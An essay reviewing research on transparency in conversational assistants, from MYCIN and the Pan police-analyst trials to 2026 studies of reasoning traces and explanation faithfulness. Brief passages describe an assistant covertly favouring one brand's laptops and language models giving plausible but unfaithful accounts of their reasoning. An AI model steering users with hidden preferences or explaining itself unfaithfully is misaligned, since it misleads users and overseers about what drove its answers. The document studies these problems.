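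The record has a standard form, for which Huynh and colleagues wrote four templates with blanks. One covers the intention that Mycroft inferred from the user's words. Another covers the skill it then ran, the data the skill sent, the service that received the data, and the response. The other two describe the item of personal data and the assistant's reply. Mycroft fills in the blanks as it runs, and a separate auditing skill saves the values. When a user asks which services received their personal data, the auditing skill assembles the values into a graph and searches it for personal data included in requests to outside services. It then reports what it finds in a sentence. In their demonstration, the reply concerned the user's location.

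This trail explains only part of a result. A user can see which intention and which service lay behind a weather forecast, but not how the service produced it. The trail is more useful for verification. An app may do more or less than its privacy policy states, and the log lets the user compare the two. The log could also reveal changes over time. Huynh and colleagues imagine a garage door that normally opens for a few minutes at about 8:00 and 18:00 on weekdays. Software could learn this pattern from the log and alert the owner if a voice command opened the door at night.

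Existing technology and open standards were enough to build the prototype, so Huynh and colleagues call the lack of such records in commercial assistants "fundamentally a business decision rather than a technical limitation". Their argument is strong for the simplest kind of log. Amazon and Google could record each request for personal data and the intention that triggered it, because apps must make these requests through a system that the companies control.

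It is weaker for data that has already reached an app. Mycroft's developers could follow data through its skills because they had the code for both, whereas many apps for commercial assistants run on their own developers' computers. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could force these apps to keep honest logs, and they describe a complete audit trail as "a considerable technical and business challenge". They reply that companies chose this architecture. That is a fair point about responsibility, but a company that wanted to change the architecture now would still face a real engineering problem, and it would have to protect the logs, which contain personal data.

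For a language-model assistant, the argument applies to everything outside the model. The surrounding software already handles the system prompt, search queries and retrieved pages, so it could save them all. The journalist who asked about two companies could then see how little the assistant had searched. A company that withholds this record does so by choice, though it may have respectable reasons, such as security.

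A log of this kind is not an account of the model's reasoning. Suppose a shopping assistant based on a language model favours Marlow's laptops. The log will contain the cause if it is a line in the system prompt. But if the preference came from training, the log will show only a prompt with no instruction to favour Marlow, an ordinary search and the recommendation, none of which explains the preference. The company might be willing to disclose the cause but not know it.

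### From named steps to open-ended models

| System | Explaining results | Inspecting goals and constraints | Verifying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Yes, back to the rules and the physician's own answers | Goals and rules, but not the reasons for them | Physicians can check how it read WHY; rule explanations come from the rules themselves |
| DAISY | Yes, for requests it has learned | Search steps, but not gaps in the data | Users can compare the steps with their question; auditors can test each action |
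| Mycroft with audit trail | In part: the intention, data and service involved | Where data goes, but not what happens to it there | Users can compare the log with stated policies, if the apps report accurately |

All of these explanations depend on parts that a developer has named. MYCIN has rules, DAISY has actions and Mycroft has skills, and each name corresponds to code that does what the name suggests, as in Pan. A language model's weights are unlabelled, so a template cannot translate them into an explanation.

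Adding more named parts may not be enough to handle new kinds of task. Wahde and Virgolin expect the number of actions to grow very slowly as an agent takes on new tasks, but they base this on six kinds of request, all of them lookups. Nobody knows which actions would cover drafting a letter of complaint or commenting on a poem. The paper's comparison with GPT-3 is also out of date. Language models in 2026 are far more capable, so a designer who chose DAISY today would probably give up much more than the table shows.

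A language model could interpret the request and then call routines like DAISY's, which could report their steps exactly. But the model would still determine which routine to call and how to present the outcome, just as the added network treated a search for Indian food as a question about Restaurant Alimentum. Developers could also have the model describe those choices in DAISY's style, with "first", "then" and "finally". But DAISY's sentences come from actions it has just run, whereas a language model can generate a convincing list of steps whether or not they correspond to anything inside it.

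## Interviews and trials with police analysts

Only users can show whether they understand what a system reveals. Hepenstal and colleagues carried out three studies with intelligence analysts while developing Pan: interviews about past investigations, discussions of sample replies, and a trial of the working prototype. The trial provides the most direct evidence for their two-part definition, because only half of the analysts could inspect Pan's goals and constraints. The same team wrote the definition, built the agent, ran the trial and interpreted the analysts' remarks, so the details of each study matter.

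### Breaking questions into parts

In the first study, four analysts each spent an hour recalling a memorable investigation from start to finish. Three had worked in policing and one in defence intelligence, and all had more than three years' experience. The analysts sketched a timeline of the case, and the interviewer then asked what they had noticed, wanted and expected at the critical moments. This technique, the Critical Decision Method, is used to draw out expertise that novices lack.

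Hepenstal and colleagues used analysts' accounts from four interviews to infer 658 questions that somebody could ask a conversational agent, such as "What people are associates of victim?", and worked out what each reply would need to contain. One analyst described a kidnapping in which a witness saw a man being bundled into a car and called the police, knowing that the man was vulnerable. Nobody knew the motive, so the investigators searched for the man's associates, past convictions and telephone records. Because the researchers inferred the questions from accounts like this, the questions indicate what analysts needed to find out, but not how analysts would have worded a request.

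The researchers then divided each question into parts, following the psychologist Gary Klein's model of recognition-primed decisions. Klein developed the model from a study of fire commanders to explain how experienced people decide quickly under pressure. According to the model, they recognise a situation as familiar, and so know which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what to expect and which actions usually work. In the question about associates, the cue is the victim's name, the goal is to find associates, the expectancy is that the victim knew the kidnappers, and the action is to search for people connected to the name. Hepenstal and colleagues reasoned that analysts would find an agent's behaviour easier to follow if its description had the same parts as their own thinking.

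The parts became much simpler in software. The analyst's expectancy was a hunch about the crime, and the goal was to find suspects. Pan's expectancy was only that the relevant data existed, and its "goal" was to present a confirmation, a count or a set of details. The goals that Pan later displayed to analysts were of this simpler kind.

### Grouping questions into intentions

Many of the 658 questions call for the same steps, so Pan did not need separate code for each. To group these questions, the researchers used formal concept analysis, a mathematical method that sorts objects by the attributes they share. The table illustrates the method with four questions from the project and a simplified set of attributes.

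| Question | Starts from a cue | Searches direct records | Searches for a connecting path | Gives details | Gives a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who lives at Location 1? | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| 2. What vehicles are owned by James White? | Yes | Yes | | Yes | |
| 3. How many vehicles are in the network? | Yes | Yes | | | Yes |
| 4. Are any suspects connected to James White? | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |

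For any set of questions A, let A′ be the attributes that all of them have. For any set of attributes B, let B′ be the questions that have every one of them. The pair (A, B) is a formal concept when

A′ = B and B′ = A.

The questions in a concept have exactly its attributes in common, and no other question has them all. Questions 1 and 2 form a concept with the cue, the direct search and the details as its attributes. Adding question 3 gives a broader concept with only the cue and the direct search. All four questions share only the cue. Arranged from broadest to narrowest, the concepts form a branching diagram called a lattice.

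A concept can serve as an intention if it has an attribute for every part of Klein's model. In the small table, it needs a cue, a type of search and a form of answer, because the expectancy is the same throughout. Three concepts meet this condition: one for questions 1 and 2, one for question 3 and one for question 4. The full set of questions gave ten such concepts.

The lattice also shows which combinations are missing. No question in the table combines a path search with a count, so an analyst who asked "How many suspects are connected to James White?" would find no suitable intention. Hepenstal and colleagues designed Pan so that the analyst could then pick the path search and the count from lists, and the software would add the new concept to the lattice. A new kind of search would still require a programmer. The top of the lattice shows that all 658 questions started from details the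 user supplied, so Pan had no intention for a request such as "Has anything unusual happened this week?"

Since each attribute has its own module of code and description, the harder step is matching a user's words to the right concept. The researchers trained a text classifier for this, first replacing specific names with general terms so that it would learn the form of a question. They held back a fifth of the questions for testing, and the classifier matched over 99% of them correctly. This probably overstates its accuracy, since the test questions came from the same four interviews as the training questions and the researchers had worded them all. An analyst who phrases questions differently could still trigger the wrong search.

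### Reactions to sample replies

The second study involved four other analysts, each with more than ten years in an operational role. The researchers showed them a scripted investigation with questions and replies written by hand. In one exchange, somebody asks whether any suspects are connected to James White, and the agent replies that Frank Howes and Paul Keen were suspects in an assault on him. One version of the reply gave only this evidence, while the other added that the agent had searched for single shortest paths and would not consider more complex connections.

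Two analysts saw the shorter version first and two saw the longer one first. The researchers asked what each analyst needed to understand, what had helped and what was missing. One researcher then sorted the 114 resulting statements into themes, which were reduced to five needs. The last column of the table relates each need to the two requirements and is not part of the researchers' framework.

| Need | What analysts wanted | Requirement it bears on |
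|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The meaning of terms, the source and structure of the data, the method of search | Both |
| Continuation | Information that helps with the next question | Neither directly |
| Exploration | Access to related records and source documents, and more detail on the search | Both |
| Justification | Reasons for the answer and for the method | Both |
| Verification | Checks on the people named, the interpretation of the question, the effect of limits and the reliability of the data | Mostly the second |

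All four analysts wanted the agent to justify its replies and wanted to verify the processes behind them. Court was a large part of the reason, and one analyst asked for "reproducible steps, as a justification for court". An analyst in the first study had said that "an analyst always has to justify what they have done, so does a system." The analysts also preferred plain, impersonal replies, and one wanted to know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

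The analysts showed little interest in how the agent classified a question, beyond wanting to know how to phrase one and what other analysts had asked. This is some evidence that users care more about the search than about the statistics used to select it. However, none of these analysts had seen the classifier choose the wrong search for a question of their own.

Each sample reply also included the line "Concept match confidence = 0.92." The number was an invented value for the classifier's confidence that it had chosen the right intention. In intelligence work, "confidence" usually describes how reliable a piece of information is. An analyst could easily take the line to mean that the link between White and the two suspects was 92% certain, and one thought the number referred to "the data itself, not the classification". Hepenstal and colleagues left the line out of Pan, reporting that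 all four analysts found it misleading and confusing.

The number was meant to help users check how their question had been interpreted, which belongs to the second requirement, but it looked like part of the explanation of the result. A better label might have prevented the confusion, but the study did not try one. Even a well-labelled score would have had limited value, because a high score would indicate that the question resembled others that call for a path search, but not that the search considered only the shortest path.

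The study provides weaker evidence that analysts want to know about constraints. Hepenstal and colleagues cite three analysts who wanted to know which questions the agent could not answer or what its search had left out. But all three were discussing the longer version of the replies, which had just described such a limit, so the sample reply may have suggested the concern.

### The graph and the panel

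In *Pan*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced the agent as an early prototype for finding out what analysts need. The prototype has a separate display for each requirement.

The agent uses a network graph to explain its results. An analyst who asks a question gets a short written answer and can open a graph of the people, phones, places and events behind it. Pointing at an answer highlights the relevant part of the graph, and double-clicking a node opens its details. Analysts can also add neighbouring records that the answer did not use, which may help them find something the question missed.

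Analysts can inspect Pan's goals and constraints in a panel that opens when they click a lightbulb icon. The panel describes the intention that Pan matched to the question, divided into cues, goals, actions and the other parts of Klein's model. For a question about who is linked to a phone, it lists the phone and "person" as cues and shows that the search returns only data that directly relates the two. It also lists similar intentions, with their differences and examples of questions that trigger them. An analyst who wanted indirect links can therefore see that the search did not include them and how to ask for them.

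### The trial with ten analysts

For the third study, the researchers recruited ten analysts from the police, the National Crime Agency, the military and the prison service. They paired analysts with similar backgrounds and experience, then split each pair between two groups. Both groups had the written answers and the graph. One group also had the panel, and the researcher encouraged its members to use it. The researchers switched off the feature for creating new intentions.

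The case was fictional but based on a real investigation from the first study. Somebody had used a phone called IDMOB1 to send the message "I'll buy the gun" to Dan Govey, a criminal linked to an organised crime group, DGX Bodywork. The analysts had to suggest who owned IDMOB1. The evidence could not prove any answer, but the researchers expected the analysts to at least consider Paul Richards, who had connections to both the phone and the group. Because of the pandemic, the analysts took part by video call. They told a researcher what to ask, and the researcher operated Pan and shared the screen. Each analyst asked roughly 14 questions.

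All ten analysts formed a hypothesis supported by evidence. One analyst without the panel noticed that IDMOB1 had contacted Susan Leech's phone six times but two other phones only once each. Since Richards had been involved in a domestic incident with Leech, the analyst reasoned that IDMOB1 might be his. Another asked whether the link between Leech and her phone came from a call she had made to the police, earlier call data or a previous investigation, and could find the source through the graph. For these purposes the graph met the first requirement well. Showing the full data structure made the explanation more complete but harder to read, and several analysts found the graph cluttered because it included a node for each person's or object's part in an event.

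Understanding the graph also depended on the user's training. In an earlier trial, Hepenstal and colleagues had found that people with little experience of network analysis misread the graph and could not explain the result, even when they understood what the system had done. This is limited but useful evidence that the two requirements are separate in practice.

The panel helped with what the graph could not show. Analyst 4, the one who mistook "no shortest path" for "no path", had asked about a connection between Richards and DGX Bodywork. After reading the panel, the analyst decided to look at everything around Richards instead. A few minutes later, Pan displayed a path between DGX Bodywork and another company. Analyst 4 remarked that this was only the shortest path and planned two more questions to find others.

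Two more analysts who had the panel changed how they worded their questions. Analyst 1 had learned that asking about "associated" people or things produced only direct links, and asked to "go looser" by using the word "connection". Analyst 8 read that a search had covered only direct links between two people, and then asked for anything that linked to both.

Analyst 3, who did not have the panel, also worked out that "connections" included indirect links, but assumed it included all of them and so discounted a key suspect. Analyst 2, also without the panel, saw one route between Govey and Richards, assumed it was the only one, and disregarded Leech as "a red herring". Both analysts read the links on the graph correctly but wrongly assumed that it showed all of them.

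Pan's searches had three levels of difficulty: direct searches, searches for a shortest path of up to three steps, and searches for similar people or things, in which the rules varied with the question. Analysts without the panel understood the direct searches from the graph alone, but showed no such understanding of the other two. A display of goals and constraints may therefore add little when a system only looks up one record, but much more when it decides how far to search.

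### What the remarks and timings can support

Hepenstal and colleagues transcribed the sessions and found 227 remarks about the system or the case. All except those about the initial briefing fitted the explanation framework from the second study, which they took as validation of the framework. The test was undemanding because the framework has categories as broad as "data" and "response", so almost anything an analyst might say about a database would fit one of them.

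After the exercise, the researchers asked the analysts what they might need to know about the whole system. According to Hepenstal and colleagues, those who had used the panel wanted to inspect and verify goals and constraints, while those who had not wanted explanations of the data. For example, Analyst 4 wanted to know "what hasn't been picked up", and Analyst 2 wanted to know where the data came from.

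The two groups' answers overlap more than this suggests. Analyst 6, who had the panel, asked what the system would "sit on to work" and what its known limitations were. Analyst 9, who did not, asked "what the system sits on", meaning which police databases it could reach. The researchers classed Analyst 6's answer under goals and constraints and Analyst 9's under data. Analyst 10, also without the panel, asked what categories the system searched and whether these included finance. The researchers classed this under data too, although it is a question about a constraint.

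Any difference between the groups may be due to the panel itself, since analysts who have just spent most of an hour reading about search limits are likely to mention them. This weakens the claim that analysts want such information without prompting, but not the case for providing it. An undisclosed limit is easy to overlook, so people who have never seen one described would probably not ask about it. The analysts' requests are therefore a poor measure of what they need, and their mistakes during the exercise are better evidence.

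Hepenstal and colleagues examined those mistakes in their 2023 analysis of the same exercise. They counted remarks that showed understanding or misunderstanding, along with gaps of more than three minutes between questions, and converted the counts to rates per ten minutes. They then tested whether the group with the panel did better on five measures.

| Measure | Group with the panel | One-tailed p-value |
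|---|---|---|
| Remarks showing understanding of the system | Significantly more | 0.042 |
| Remarks showing misunderstanding of the system | Significantly fewer | 0.005 |
| Gaps of more than three minutes | Significantly fewer | 0.009 |
| Remarks showing understanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.485 |
| Remarks showing misunderstanding of the case | No significant difference | 0.364 |

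A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the panel had no effect. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the predicted direction. Using one here is debatable because Hepenstal and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that transparency could harm reasoning by adding to mental workload. A two-tailed test would double the first three values to about 0.084, 0.010 and 0.018. Running five tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, so a p-value must be below 0.01. With both adjustments, the result for misunderstanding is right at the threshold and the other two are above it.

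The researchers counted the remark "Paul does have a shortest path connection to bodyworks" as evidence that Analyst 1 understood the system, because the analyst acknowledged how the search worked. But analysts with the panel could read the term "shortest path" there, so some of their apparent understanding may have been repetition of the panel's vocabulary. Frequent use of such terms would also reveal which group an analyst belonged to, so whoever classified the remarks could hardly have done so blind.

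The result for misunderstanding is more convincing because it does not depend on an average. All five analysts without the panel misunderstood the system's processes. Two analysts in the other group also had a misunderstanding before they read the panel, but both corrected themselves once they had read it. In each pair, therefore, only the analyst without the panel was left with a misunderstanding. If the panel had no effect and a coin toss had decided which analyst in each pair received it, the probability of this pattern would be (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The papers do not say that the panel was assigned at random, and somebody still had to judge what counted as a misunderstanding. But Analyst 4's correction took ten seconds and followed directly from reading the panel, so it is hard to attribute to anything else.

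The findings on speed are less secure. Analysts with the panel reached a hypothesis sooner, even though reading the panel takes time. But there were only about a dozen long gaps in the exercise, and the researcher partly determined when an analyst finished, by starting to ask for a hypothesis once the analyst had found Richards's connections to the phone and the group. The researcher followed a script but knew which analysts had the panel. Sessions lasted no more than about an hour, so nobody had time to learn through use how Pan tends to behave. With a few weeks' practice, analysts without the panel might have caught up, or become more confident in their wrong assumptions.

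Having a researcher operate the software reduced the effect of differences in participants' skill with it. It also meant that participants did not have to remember to open the panel, whereas an analyst working alone under pressure might never click on the lightbulb. The trial therefore supports a claim only about people who read a description of a search. It did not compare the panel with a simpler alternative, such as ten minutes of training on how Pan searches.

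The trial largely left out two parts of the definition. Nearly every useful discovery concerned a constraint, such as the limit of three steps. Pan's goals were only forms of answer, and it had no hidden preference like the one that favoured Marlow's laptops, so the trial cannot show whether a panel would help users deal with such a preference. The analysts checked only whether Pan had interpreted their question as they meant it. They had no reason to suspect that the panel's descriptions were false and no way to test them. Some would have liked to check more, including Analyst 1, who wanted to "reverse engineer" an answer to see whether the query matched the one an analyst would have written.

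### Evidence from outside the exercise

*Designing a Transparent Conversational System for Intelligence Analysis*, Hepenstal's thesis, mentions a further study that validated the findings and indicated that the National Crime Agency might eventually use the system. Auckland University of Technology has embargoed the full text until February 2028, so outsiders cannot yet check the study's size or design. The thesis's abstract also states that analysts without transparency "could not form hypotheses as effectively". The published trial only partly supports this. Analyst 3's mistake affected a hypothesis, but all ten analysts produced a plausible one, and the case had no correct answer, so the trial could not measure which group was more accurate.

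*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) reports a later qualitative study, by another team, of what people in one law enforcement agency need from AI. Participants wanted a system that could process large volumes of data efficiently, and their requirements included accuracy, justification, trustworthiness, and the ability to scale up and adapt. The demand for justification matches what the analysts told Hepenstal and colleagues, even though these participants had not just used Pan. Supporting records alone could satisfy much of that demand, so the finding is more clearly relevant to explaining results than to inspecting goals and constraints.

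## Experiments on what users gain from explanations

Pan's trial involved ten trained analysts and an agent with a small set of fixed searches. In the experiments of 2025 and 2026, members of the public mostly used language-model assistants, and some experiments had several hundred participants. The larger samples make the averages more reliable, but few of these experiments measured transparency in the 2019 sense, which would mean asking participants to explain an answer or to say what limits the system worked under. Most measured what explanations are supposed to achieve, such as better decisions and well-placed trust.

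### Reasoning traces and test scores

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admission tests. Participants had to use an AI chat beside the problems at least once per problem. One group saw only answers from OpenAI's GPT-5, and another saw GPT-5's answers with a short summary of its reasoning. A third group saw a full reasoning trace and had to press a button to reveal the answer. Because OpenAI does not release GPT-5's full traces, this group used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b. The researchers chose problems on which both models scored five out of ten, so a participant who copied every answer would also have scored five.

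| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the chat felt, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The summary did not measurably change scores, but it raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and enjoyment by about 0.45. The full trace raised trust and enjoyment by similar amounts but lowered scores by about half a standard deviation. Everyone overestimated their results. The group that saw the full trace overestimated the most, by 2.44 problems, compared with 1.74 for the group that saw only answers.

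Traces also did not help participants tell which of their answers to doubt. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, was only about five to seven points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, and this gap did not differ reliably between the groups. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking while using AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others.

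The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is more direct, because GPT-5 produced both. The group with the full trace had a different, smaller model, a longer text and a button to press. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have handled less well, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores came from the trace itself. The length of the trace is a plausible cause. Some participants complained about it, and one asked the model to "dumb it down". *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that traces from DeepSeek R1 worked well for training other models, but that people rated them harder to follow and more tiring than summaries.

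Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but probably not enough to solve problems from India's engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

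| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures fit this for one-sided arguments but not for traces, which hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted. Traces raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points, and participants who saw them judged as accurately overall as those who saw both sides. Each group had 25 people, so every percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, and most of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

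Full traces therefore lowered performance in one experiment and perhaps raised it in the other, possibly because the participants differed in how well they could solve the problems themselves. Fernandes and colleagues' participants often could, so a long trace may have replaced better thinking of their own. Most people given the entrance exam problems had little reasoning of their own for a trace to replace. Palod and colleagues' results are consistent with this, although the subgroups are small. When participants said they knew the answer, they judged the AI correctly 80% of the time without an explanation and 64% of the time with a trace. When they said they could not solve the problem, the trace improved their accuracy from 47% to 59%.

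### Explaining searches, sources and predictions

Users who ask an assistant about public records do not know which records it consulted, whereas users solving a logic problem already have all the relevant information. In *Effective use of open data portals for social good*, Schelhorn, Gnewuch and Maedche (2026) built an assistant that turns a citizen's question into a database query. After civil servants in a German city tried an early version, the researchers concluded that people needed explanations to check its answers. They then had the assistant describe its reasoning steps in ordinary language and tested it with 223 Texas residents on the state's official data.

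The reasoning steps helped participants interpret the data and find information. However, adding a catalogue of the available data beside the chat made their understanding less complete and less accurate. Schelhorn and colleagues suggest that direct access to raw data overwhelmed participants.

This result fits poorly with the 2019 definition, because a catalogue can show users where a search stops. But the definition allows that citizens who rarely work with databases may get nothing from a list that an analyst would want.

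Participants who got a clearer picture from the reasoning steps also tended to see the government as more transparent, and so to trust it more. Texas had already published the data the assistant used, so this extra trust came from a better interface rather than a more open government.

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) varied only how an assistant that searched the web displayed information about its sources. In the study, 372 people were asked to write a short essay with the assistant's help on a policy question, such as whether the United States should provide universal health care. All participants could see each source's title, website and a short extract. Depending on the group, these details appeared in a list that opened with a click, a card that popped up over the citation, a list below the reply, or a sidebar where each source sat next to its citation.

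The pop-up card made it easiest to check a source without interrupting the work. The sidebar was most useful when replies contained many citations. Its users then scored higher than the others on an automated assessment of critical thinking and how well they combined evidence. However, all participants had watched a video about the display and had to cite at least four sources. Ordinary users, who have no such requirement, might ignore the sidebar.

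An assistant can also explain another AI system's predictions. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI stands for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to decide whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their minds. They could find out, for example, which details of the application had mattered most, or the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Some got these explanations from a dashboard and others through a conversation.

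The conversation gave people slightly more understanding and trust than the dashboard. But users of both relied on the AI when they should not have, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. He et al. attribute this to an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. Getting a fluent reply to any question may strengthen that illusion, since the conversation doesn't show users which questions they failed to ask.

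### Telling users what an agent can do

Experiments on the second requirement are fewer and smaller. In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) tested a voice agent that recommends recipes. When the basic version did not understand a user, it only asked the user to repeat the request. The other version described the misunderstanding. If it had recognised an intention that did not fit the conversation, it named that intention and said what it had expected instead.

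The researchers analysed the results of 52 people, who each had three conversations with one version of the agent. Users of the more informative version spoke in significantly longer utterances, but their understanding of what the agent could do was not significantly more accurate. Both groups' understanding improved with practice. A modest benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of this size, and participants received most of the extra information only when something had gone wrong.

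With practice, users may also learn more about what an agent can do than about the limits of its search. When someone asks the recipe agent for something it cannot do, the failure is usually obvious. But nothing shows them that a search stopped one step too early, however long they use the system.

Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, 2025) observed 16 people who regularly searched with AI assistants. Each person used four versions of an assistant. The first showed only the answer. The second added links to sources, the third also showed how the assistant had reworded the question as a search query, and the fourth added a yes-or-no label for whether the answer matched the source documents. Showing the reworded query lets users inspect the assistant in a small way, because they can compare the query with what they meant.

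Most participants had too vague an idea of how the assistant worked to explain a particular search. Some thought of its information as both unstructured text and a structured database. The added details made the system easier to interpret only for people who already had a fairly complete understanding of it. Satisfaction fell as the interface revealed more. The participants came from the researchers' own circle and rated their technical knowledge at about 8 out of 10 on average, so the general public would probably have understood less.

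Lower satisfaction may be appropriate, because users should be less satisfied with an answer if the label shows that it does not match its sources. Chen and colleagues made a similar argument about trust in unreliable agents. Lower satisfaction is a problem if it only reflects a cluttered display, but an average from 16 people is not enough to distinguish the two causes.

### Cleo and its penalties

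Cleo, the laptop adviser that Schott and colleagues presented in 2026, discloses its method in more detail than any other system in these studies. A language model turns the user's wishes into requirements and writes the replies, but ordinary code does the ranking. It removes laptops with the wrong brand or type of graphics processor, then gives each remaining laptop a penalty:

total penalty = price + memory + storage + screen size

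Each penalty term is 0 if the laptop meets the requirement and grows the further the laptop falls short. The laptop with the lowest total comes first, and the code breaks ties by price and customer rating. A "Why this ranking?" button opens a table of these penalties. The table uses the same calculations as the ranking, so it cannot leave out a term that the ranking includes. A legend describes the tie-break, which the team's 2024 adviser did not explain.

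Even so, an example in the paper shows how hard it is to describe a calculation accurately. According to the legend, a price penalty of 0.25 means that a laptop is 25% over budget. One laptop costs £1,291 against a budget of £1,000, which is 29% over, but the table appears to give it a penalty of 0.58. A user who trusted the legend would conclude that it cost £1,580. The storage penalty for the other laptop is also about twice what a simple percentage would give. The code probably doubles both terms, but the legend doesn't mention this. A user would therefore misread the penalties even if they were exactly the ones that produced the ranking.

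In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) then watched seven people in the United Kingdom use a laptop adviser. They cite the Cleo paper for the system they tested, so the adviser is Cleo, although their description does not use that name. By then the explanation opened with a chart and a written summary, and users could reach the penalty table with one more click.

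Participants found the adviser easy to use overall, and six of the seven would use or try such a tool. The researchers identified seven problems. The only one they rated as serious was that four participants had trouble with the ranking explanation. One of them objected that "the penalty is a negative thing" and felt that the scale was reversed. Another asked why the price penalty was 34% and preferred raw numbers to a system that was "inventing penalties".

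The second of these participants was also confused because a laptop had lost points for its storage, although they had never asked for a particular amount. Schott and colleagues treat this as part of the problem with the explanation. It could equally be a success for inspection, because the table showed that Cleo had inferred a requirement the user did not have. The participant needed a way to remove it, so the researchers recommend showing inferred requirements for users to confirm or correct.

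Two participants worried that a commercial adviser might steer them towards more expensive laptops. A third found the answers "transparent and fair", with no apparent agenda. This impression was presumably correct, since Cleo's ranking has no term like Marlow's bonus, but the participant could not check it, and an adviser with such a bonus could use the same tone. The study had no comparison group and only one researcher classified the problems, so it can reveal difficulties but not how common they are.

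### Distraction and overconfidence

Whether an explanation looks like an improvement can depend on the measure used. A company would show users the full traces that Fernandes and colleagues tested if it judged its assistant by enjoyment, but would remove them if it judged by accuracy. A company that cared most about satisfaction might remove the sources and search queries that Degachi and colleagues added, even though some users understood the system better with them.

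Results like these support the objection that transparency can do more harm than good. It may distract people, as the data catalogue apparently did in Texas, or make them overconfident. People may find a trace helpful simply because it convinces them. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not, but they judged the AI correctly less often when they found the trace helpful (56% of the time, compared with 67%).

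The usual reply is that the effect depends on the form and timing of the explanation, and the evidence on form is reasonably good. He and Liu's sidebar contained the same source details as the other displays but supported better thinking when there were many citations. *eTracer* (2026) tested 30 people on replies whose sentences they could click to see evidence. Participants could recognise when a sentence conflicted with other evidence if the display included contradicting passages as well as supporting ones. Palod and colleagues' arguments for and against an answer had a similar purpose and led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, though the differences were small for a sample of that size. He and colleagues also cite Chiang and Yin, who found that a tutorial on an AI system's limitations reduced over-reliance. This is some of the most direct support for telling users about constraints,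 and it suggests that doing so before the task can work.

The evidence on timing is less clear. Fernandes and colleagues recommend that assistants ask for the user's own reasoning before showing an answer or a trace. Their experiment partly tested this by making the group with the full trace press a button to see the answer, which was meant to encourage people to think first. That group did worst, but it had already read the model's reasoning by then. In the loan experiment, people had to commit to a decision before seeing any advice, and they still relied on the AI too much. This step may have helped a little, but there was no comparison group that skipped it.

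The objection is therefore a good reason to test explanations before adding them to a product, but a weaker reason to withhold the information. Users who ignore a well-designed description of a search limit are no worse off than if they had never had it, and some who read it will avoid a mistake, as analysts did in Pan's trial. Designers can also hide details such as a data catalogue until a user asks for them.

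### Helpful explanations that may be false

All these experiments are limited because people can find an explanation clear and reassuring even if it does not describe how the system reached its answer. Fernandes and colleagues deliberately set aside whether traces reflect the model's computation and studied them as something users read.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, the highest rate for any type of explanation, but only 57% of the full traces. However, the one-sided arguments had the weakest connection to how the answers were produced. DeepSeek R1 had produced the answers, and a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the arguments afterwards. V3 could argue for an answer but could not report how R1 had reached it.

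Trust ratings do not reliably show whether an explanation is faithful either. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Palod and colleagues, found that people trusted replies with unfaithful explanations as much as replies with genuine ones when they saw each kind separately.

Better tests of comprehension would help to a limited extent. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers plant errors in traces and ask participants to find both the errors and the step that leads most directly to the answer. This tests comprehension more directly than asking whether a trace seemed useful. Still, answering every question correctly would show only that a participant understood the text.

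## Experiments on whether a model's explanation is faithful

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the answer, not just to the degree that it sounds plausible. To measure this, researchers have to either change the model or its input and see whether the explanation changes too, or examine the calculations inside the model.

A language-model assistant will nearly always reply fluently to "why did you say that?" MYCIN answered such questions by looking up a record of the rules it had tried, but a language model has no such record. It generates its explanation the same way it generated the original answer. Because its training data contains many examples of people giving reasons, it can produce a sensible reason for almost any answer. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions classic experiments, described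 by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which participants confidently gave reasons that had demonstrably not caused their choices.

Users may treat three kinds of text as an explanation:

- An after-the-fact answer, which the model generates when somebody asks about an earlier reply.
- A list of sources, which links statements in the reply to web pages or documents.
- A reasoning trace, which the model generates before the answer, so that the answer can depend on it.

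### How a model adds 36 and 59

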